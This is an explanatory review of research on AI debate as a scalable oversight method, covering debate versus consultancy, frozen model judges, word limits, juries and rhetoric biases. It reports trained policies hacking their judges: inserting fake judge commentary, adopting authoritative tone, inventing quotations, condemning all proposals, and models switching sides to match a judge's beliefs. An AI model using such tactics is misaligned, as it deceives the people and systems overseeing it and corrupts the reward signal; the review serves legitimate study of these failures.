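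Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so a judge's bias towards that answer helps both and should rarely decide which one wins. But a preference for length or a confident tone can decide every pair. Training on these pairs is therefore much more vulnerable to biases that either side can exploit than to a bias for one answer. It also doesn't teach the model which answer to give.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
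|---|---|---|
| Change in judge accuracy after training on verdicts | +4 points | No clear change |
| Judge accuracy, averaged over training | 77% | 68% |
| Change in the amount quoted from the story | +96% | −70% |
| Correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The last two rows suggest why only debate improved the judge's accuracy. Debaters learned to quote more, which helps any judge who can't see the story. Consultants quoted less, though the fall was barely significant, and they became more repetitive, with 98% of the quotations in their second speeches having already appeared in their first. Consultants also learned arguments that worked better on the training judge than on another model, which is an early sign of judge hacking.

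Ensembled consultancy gave 72% accuracy and double consultancy gave 75%. Verdicts were as accurate after one-round debates, which had no rebuttals, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent may still matter during training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one and so earns less reward.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a weaker model's verdicts to train a stronger model to solve mathematics problems. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but did not show them to the judge or the debaters.

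One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both the generator, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It was frozen, meaning that training never changed it. By itself the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. A debate ran as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
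2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If Alice gets six votes, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Alice and Bob also reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

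The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with no Bob and a judge that read only the solution. Another run used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewarded Alice for matching the known answer. Its performance is a rough ceiling for the other methods.

The judge in this debate evaluates one solution rather than choosing between two. After hearing an argument that the solution is wrong, the judge decides whether it is right.

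### Measuring whether the judge still discriminates

Because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts every solution, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. With TP for right solutions accepted, TN for wrong ones rejected, FP for wrong ones accepted and FN for right ones rejected, the formula is

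MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right both before and after some training, and that she has merely become more persuasive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right solutions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Share accepted | 70% | 93% |
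| Judge accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Alice's reward rises by a third, but her mathematics doesn't improve. The judge's accuracy falls only a little, while the MCC drops by half. The researchers used a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

In the baseline, reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and Alice's accuracy climbed to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The highest accuracies on held-out problems were:

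| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.74% |
| Checked answers (RLVR) | 77.30% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and checked answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The percentage is uncertain because it relies on only one run on checked answers, alongside three baseline runs and four debate runs. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its reported interval, the same gain of 2.11 points would make up 66% of the gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

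They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Finding the peak requires known answers, and a developer who lacks them can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch went to Alice's solutions, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training.

In the baseline, Alice used crude tricks such as adopting an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed, and adding commentary written as if it came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained this fake commentary. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

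Other errors were mathematical. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to a pile, and a secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge repeated her assumption and accepted her answer.

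When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, so they are easy to learn from a few examples, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

Even with debate, Alice still took shortcuts, and Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording as well as point out steps she had skipped. Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to present the strongest evidence against Alice in another. Training produced the same adversarial behaviour either way, because he received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

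In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob with the known answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a better critic helps only if the judge uses the criticism properly.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. The baseline was hacked quickly, while debate with a single critique was more robust. Letting Alice also answer the critique produced the highest judge MCC and the highest accuracy for Alice. With this rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge without it. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

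The arguments got worse. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice's rebuttals became just as aggressive. But the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and Alice's first answers improved. In this case an extra turn countered the judge's errors even though neither debater had learned to argue honestly.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team argues that critique quality is mostly a means to an end, since a developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who must make the best case for a client, guilty or not.

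Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the DeepMind team's claim that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, without debate, and compared 12 combinations of policy and judge. Hacking went further when the judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69). By late in training, the best judge accepted roughly half of the wrong answers and the others accepted 76% to 99%. Two comparisons chosen in advance also contradicted the idea that the gap in ability sets the speed of hacking, though 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability. The DeepMind experiment cannot separate them either, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

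### Why the critic needed a word limit

The DeepMind results depend on a rule that kept critiques short. In preliminary runs without it, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. When nearly every solution loses, right and wrong ones earn almost the same reward, so Alice has little to learn from.

Either debater can exploit a judge's preference for length, and in the simple model with two equal debaters the bias cancels out. Alice's solutions had no word limit, so she could have written more too. But their roles were unequal. As the team's post explains, Bob sees the solution and fits his critique to it, while Alice has to prepare for every critique he might write. Bob also always argues for rejection, so if length helps him more than her, the judge becomes biased against all solutions.

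The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew as they went further over. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy did not drop. In one game with a 100-word limit, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive solutions. Bob pointed out that at her chosen value it had only one real solution, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

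A word limit stops debaters from exploiting the judge's bias but doesn't remove it. The limit also restricts honest critics, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. And it addresses only a weakness the researchers had noticed. Even under the limit, Bob used bold type, capitals and claims of catastrophic flaws to persuade the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players. Their main finding, that a critic reduced hacking by Alice, held only after they had stopped the critic from hacking the judge too.

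### Two solutions side by side

The same project tested a preference comparison of the kind used in RLHF. The judge saw two of the policy's solutions to one problem and picked one as better, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, even with the total number of judgments matched. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the wrong one harder to believe, but the judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness.

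Part of the problem may come from pairs in which both solutions are right or both are wrong. The judge can't pick a winner on correctness in these pairs, but one solution still gets the full reward and the other gets nothing. A judge who assesses each solution separately can give both the same reward. But the experiment was preliminary, and the researchers did not study in detail what the policy had learned.

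Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar weakness without any training. They took the answer that a judge model had ranked lower in a pair and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and in 9% when it scored each answer from 1 to 7. In another test, where both answers followed every instruction, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare a tie. The four judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

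Frequent ties can also hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of choosing among several responses, reports that scoring each response separately produced ties in 67% of pairs. In a test with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison recovered much of the information the scores had lost. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models ranked descriptions of a simulated landing craft more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. The stronger judge gained more from comparing because, when scoring, it gave so many descriptions the same very high or very low score.

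Comparing answers helps a judge notice small differences, whether or not they matter. This makes the verdict more informative when one answer is better. But the verdict between two equally right answers rewards whatever else distinguishes them, and a policy trained for long enough can learn to produce those features.

None of these tests includes rebuttals between the two answers, so they don't measure what rebuttals would add to a comparison. A debate over two proposed solutions could measure this, but Wells, Velja and colleagues found such debates hard to run (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). When debaters could choose their own answers, they often proposed essentially the same solution and then agreed or argued about superficial details. The researchers therefore used one proposer and one critic in their main experiment,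 as the DeepMind team did.

### Better answers from a judge who gets worse

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B itself in others. They tested a debate with one proposal and one critique, and a longer one in which the proposer then replied and the critic responded. For comparison, they trained on the judge's verdict without a critic and on checked answers.

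The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weaker judge, final accuracy for both kinds of debate fell between that of the run without a critic and that of the run trained on checked answers. With the stronger judge, the four methods' results were too close to tell apart.

In the longer debates, the weaker judge's verdicts were correct much less often after the debaters had trained for about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes began by agreeing with the proposer and turned against the proposal only in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

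Answers can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate. In an invented example, 70% of proposals are right. At first the judge accepts 80% of the right proposals and 50% of the wrong ones. Later, under the critic's influence, it accepts only 30% and 5%, and its accuracy falls from 71% to about 50%. But a right proposal is still 25 percentage points more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one, compared with 30 before, so the proposer still does best by being right. A bias against all proposals does little harm as long as that difference remains. In the DeepMind runs without word limits, the critic apparently eliminated it.

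Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only when a proposal is rejected, give it nothing for honesty, and let it have the last word. They suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that a criticism is bogus, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

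Those features alone can't explain why the DeepMind debates went better, because Bob had the same incentive and, in the main experiment, also had the last word. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most of the solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy still had room to improve at both mathematics and critiques. If this explanation is right, some of the improvement in the Qwen runs may have come from learning to reason within the limit, which would help explain why accuracy rose even without a critic.

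The length of the critiques may matter too. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, far more than the 50 to 150 words the DeepMind team allowed Bob. Nobody has run both set-ups with the same limit, so it is unclear how much of the difference length explains. The Qwen results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. They describe the results as an illustration and do not claim that one method beats another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reviews both projects, calls preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

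The projects also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that Alice and Bob have to learn together. Using best-of-N, Arcadia Alignment found that improving the critic added little over a fixed one. Both results could hold, because a policy has thousands of training steps to learn which errors a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N gives it only a few dozen tries at each problem.

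A theoretical result raises the same doubt about opposition. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who must learn the judge's rule from its verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the truth but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also prove that, for any fixed number *d* above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels cause only about *k* extra mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, in which the errors can fall wherever they do most damage, so they do not predict how a typical training run will go.

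### No people among the judges

No person judged the debates in either of the 2026 training projects. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained on human verdicts is the closest any of these experiments came to human judgment. The DeepMind team expects people to design the rules and audit the results, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge at the speed training requires.

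Some of the exploits probably depend on the judge being a model, since a person is unlikely to mistake a paragraph in Alice's solution for their own opinion. But the people who judged Parrish and colleagues' debates also favoured longer arguments. A 150-word limit kept training stable with Flash Lite as judge, but nobody has trained debaters against human verdicts for long enough to find out what limits that would need.

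## Judges who already hold a belief

A judge's prior belief is the clearest case of bias toward one answer, because only the debater who defends that belief can benefit from it. The reading experiments could reveal little about this bias because the judges rarely had views on the stories. In two later studies, human judges reported their beliefs before the debate began. One study used a subject on which many people had firm views, and the other used subjects that most people know little about.

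### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

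Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either one. The debaters could cite web pages, but the judge had to rely on what they said about them. For each claim, the researchers supplied both reliable sources and misinformation, so a citation was much weaker evidence than a verified quotation from a story. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

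| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract credits debate with improving accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy in debate with final accuracy in consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The rest of the gap between debate and consultancy comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised sceptics' accuracy. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1% of the time. The two groups' gains from debate over consultancy did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.13).

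Before the sessions, mainstream judges and sceptics were right about equally often. A judge's general view of the pandemic was therefore little indication of whether they were wrong about a particular claim, so comparing the two groups is a weak test of how debate affects a false belief. The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those less than 40% confident in it switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those more than 70% confident. After consultancy, 41.9% of these confident judges switched, though the difference from debate could be chance.

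Debate also improved the match between confidence and correctness. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues had all 68 judges take part in consultancies first, then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which may account for some of debate's 10-point lead. Their accuracy beforehand was only about 2 points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims.

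### Discoveries few people know about

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has done so reliably. They then chose between two specific statements, one consistent with each general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

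Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each participant judged only one debate and then answered the specific question again. The study used 507 people in five conditions, of whom 92 judged an ordinary debate and 80 questioned a consultant:

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
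| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall rise in debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the fall in consultancy is not. Within debate, neither belief group's change is significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. Consultancy still raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% in debate.

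A significant change in one condition but not the other does not establish that the conditions differ, and the researchers report no direct test between debate and consultancy for human judges. Rough tests using the published counts give a p-value of about 0.25 for final accuracy (53 of 92 judges against 39 of 80) and about 0.03 for how much judges changed, the latter before any correction for the number of tests.

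The two calculations disagree because the debate group started 10 points behind, which left it more room to improve. Its members were right only 41.3% of the time before reading any arguments, which is worse than guessing. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18).

Besides adding an opponent, the debate condition also had judges read up to 600 words of argument from a finished transcript, while consultancy judges read up to 300 but could ask questions. The rules may have handicapped the liars too, because each debater had to reason from the general belief behind its statement. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the liar had to maintain that no such aircraft worked reliably. A liar free to choose its own argument would probably have avoided that position.

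Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. The researchers think the benefit carried over, but the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

### Correcting false beliefs and protecting true ones

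Overall accuracy combines judges who moved towards the truth with judges who moved away from it. Separating them, using the published figures from both studies, gives the following rates:

| | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar discoveries, debate | 35% | 11% |
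| Unfamiliar discoveries, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy in both studies came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Debate did not correct wrong answers more often than consultancy in either study.

In the COVID-19 sessions, judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the truth, but only 45% of the time in debates, where another debater defended their mistake. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued for the false one, compared with 15% in debates. An opponent therefore makes both honest and dishonest persuasion less effective, but weakens dishonest persuasion more.

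Training on judges' verdicts rewards honesty only if the honest side wins more than half the time. Among judges with a false general belief about the unfamiliar discoveries, 20% favoured the right answer before the debate, and the honest side won 44.4% of debates. In the earlier model of bias for one answer, this is a case where debate weakens the bias without overcoming it. If all the judges held the false belief, training on their verdicts would still reward lying. With the mixture of judges in the study, the honest side won 57.6% of debates, so training would reward honesty on average, provided that debaters could not tell which kind of judge they faced.

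### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

Several of the same researchers had already tested what models do when they can tell what a judge believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed right answer. The researchers asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution was given a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

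When the models had a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the one that suited the judge, but they rarely changed sides without one. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

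Carro and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic. It resembles the sycophancy of chatbots trained with RLHF, but nobody instructs those chatbots to win anyone over. These models were instructed to, and picking the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the models would do without that instruction. But training on judges' verdicts would reward the same choice even without it, and the models can evidently already use information about a judge.

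An opponent can counter this only by defending the other side. In these debates the opponent always did, because the second model automatically received the position the first had rejected. Under the original rules of debate, however, both debaters could choose the judge's belief. Nobody would then argue against it, and the verdict would depend on which debater defended it more persuasively.

The experiment doesn't show whether switching sides would have won more debates, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was told to be objective. With this judge, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It may also mean that the judge shared the debaters' views. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a typical question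 in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed, and rated those written against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

### Beliefs in model judges

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate their human judges, giving it each participant's age, education, politics and answers about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o reached the correct answer in 77.3% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Accuracy was similar, at 78.5%, when the debaters were told about the persona, so in this case knowing the judge's beliefs did not give the liar an advantage.

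The personas captured little of how a particular person would decide. Judges with personas agreed with the corresponding people on 66% of debates, but two judges with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 61%. A developer therefore can't learn much about how debate affects real scepticism from a model that plays a sceptic and outperforms real sceptics.

Every type of model judge did better with debate than with consultancy, by 19 percentage points for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues repeated the model experiments on 184 claims about climate change, without human judges. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply lowered accuracy there, while debates gave steadier results. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by calling every claim true.

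The results on unfamiliar discoveries were less favourable to debate. Without an induced belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before debates and 78.9% afterwards, although the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first.

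To create judges with a false belief, the researchers instructed models to hold one:

| Judge | Told the true general belief, before and after debate | Told the false general belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
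| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B further into the false belief. Claude's shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but GPT-5.2's was (p < 0.001). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth, but both were still wrong in more than 70% of cases.

With Claude as the judge, consultancy did better than debate at correcting the false belief, raising accuracy from 11% to 21%. But it lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges who held the true belief. People showed a similar trade-off, except that debate did not entrench their false beliefs. A debate always includes a fluent case for whatever the judge already believes, and some models may have accepted that case.

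The model judges were assigned their beliefs and did not hold them as a person does. They were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they probably already knew most of the facts from their training data. A model that stuck to the false answer may only have been staying in character, and the researchers acknowledge that the conflicting instructions may explain some of the mixed results. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it did for the human judges but much less for the models.

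### Voting

If judges' beliefs differ, a jury might cancel some of them out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes a first test of this with people. The researchers sorted 216 people who had given their verdicts separately into 72 simulated juries, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by the judges' stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

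These gains compare votes before and after a debate, so they mostly measure the debate's effect. In a similar pool of participants, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Voting therefore seems to have added about 1 percentage point, and weighting by confidence about 4. Weighting lets one confident judge outvote two hesitant ones, which helps only if confident judges are right more often. That was true here, where verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time.

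The groups' initial beliefs affected accuracy much more than the method of counting did. The majority's accuracy after the debate was 83.3% in groups where most members began with the true general belief and 41.7% in groups where most began with the false one. Weighting by confidence raised the lower figure only to 44.4%.

The probabilities of majority voting lead to almost the same result. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

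p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Judges who already held the true belief were right 70.2% of the time after a debate, so a majority vote of three such judges would be right 79% of the time. Judges who held the false belief were right 44.4% of the time, so a majority of three would be right 42% of the time. With 25 judges, the figures would be about 98% and 29%. This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that adding independent jurors makes the majority more reliable if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

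Voting can remove errors that differ between jurors, such as a missed sentence or a misread argument, but not a false belief they all share, because that belief pushes every vote in the same direction.

A false belief held by only some jurors acts partly like random error. If developers draw jurors at random from a population split evenly between the two beliefs in the study, a single juror is right about 57% of the time and a majority of three about 61%. Choosing jurors who disagree can therefore make part of a systematic error average out, as long as jurors are right more often than wrong on average.

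The accuracy of AI judge panels depended in the same way on what the majority believed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the vote was right 95.5% of the time when two members held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two held the false one. Expanding the panels to seven members did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Deliberation and diverse panels

Jurors could also discuss the case and try to correct each other. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people each deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

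In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members tended to give in to the majority. Those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel was required to agree, the minority's rate rose to 53.8% and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of this drop occurred in panels where the majority had started with the true belief. Minority members also gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so the discussion did not move them toward the truth.

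Panels of different models did better. Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels of seven, whereas accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude copies. In the diverse panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The members of these panels also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas explains the better results. The researchers did not test voting in diverse panels.

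Every panel in these experiments included at least one judge who held the true belief, because the researchers knew the right answer and assigned the beliefs themselves. A developer can recruit judges who disagree about a known controversy, but can't balance a panel this way against a mistake that nobody has noticed.

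## Rhetoric added to one side of a debate

A judge's prior belief helps only the debater who defends it, but either debater can use jargon or write at greater length. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University added one of four kinds of rhetoric to only the true side or only the false side of a debate and recorded how often human judges chose that side.

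### Four stories and 68 debates

The debates were about four short detective stories from a website where readers vote on who did it. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused a rival, the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. The rival, Colonel Barrow, has a baggy suit with large pockets.

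Each debate had six speeches. The two sides first described the case, each choosing favorable facts, then made their accusations, and finally rebutted each other. They were instructed not to invent facts. The judges saw only the debate, not the story, and could not ask questions.

| Rhetoric | What the manipulated side did |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact and weighed everything else against it |
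| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as distorting the opponent's position |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language |
| Length | Added a second supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation |

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four kinds of rhetoric, two sides and two versions), for a total of 68 debates. The researchers recruited 400 people from 35 countries through the Prolific platform and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. That left 369 people, of whom 72 judged a plain debate and 297 a manipulated one. Each person judged a single debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for identifying the side that accused the culprit.

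### Separating influence from correctness

Measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect of the rhetoric. Rhetoric should make judges right more often when it is added to the true side and wrong more often when it is added to the false side, so the two effects cancel out. Judges were correct about 51% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates.

Liu and colleagues therefore modelled which side a judge chose, whether or not it was right. They called the side that spoke first A and the other B, and defined a signed predictor *X*, which is +1 if A used the rhetoric, −1 if B used it and 0 if neither did:

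P(judge chooses A) = σ(α + β*X*)

α measures how much judges favoured A in general, and β measures how much the rhetoric helped the side that used it. With the fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, A's predicted chance of winning was 69.3% when A used the rhetoric and 52.0% when B did. The researchers halved this difference because moving the rhetoric from B to A both removes it from one side and adds it to the other. The average shift towards the side using the rhetoric was therefore 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The researchers had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data.

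In the illustrative model of judge bias used earlier, a confident tone was worth 0.5 to either debater. The β of 0.37 is a measurement of the same kind of quantity. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when rhetoric was added to the true side and about 43% of the time when it was added to the false side. If an honest debater always spoke plainly against a liar who used these techniques, training on such verdicts would reward lying.

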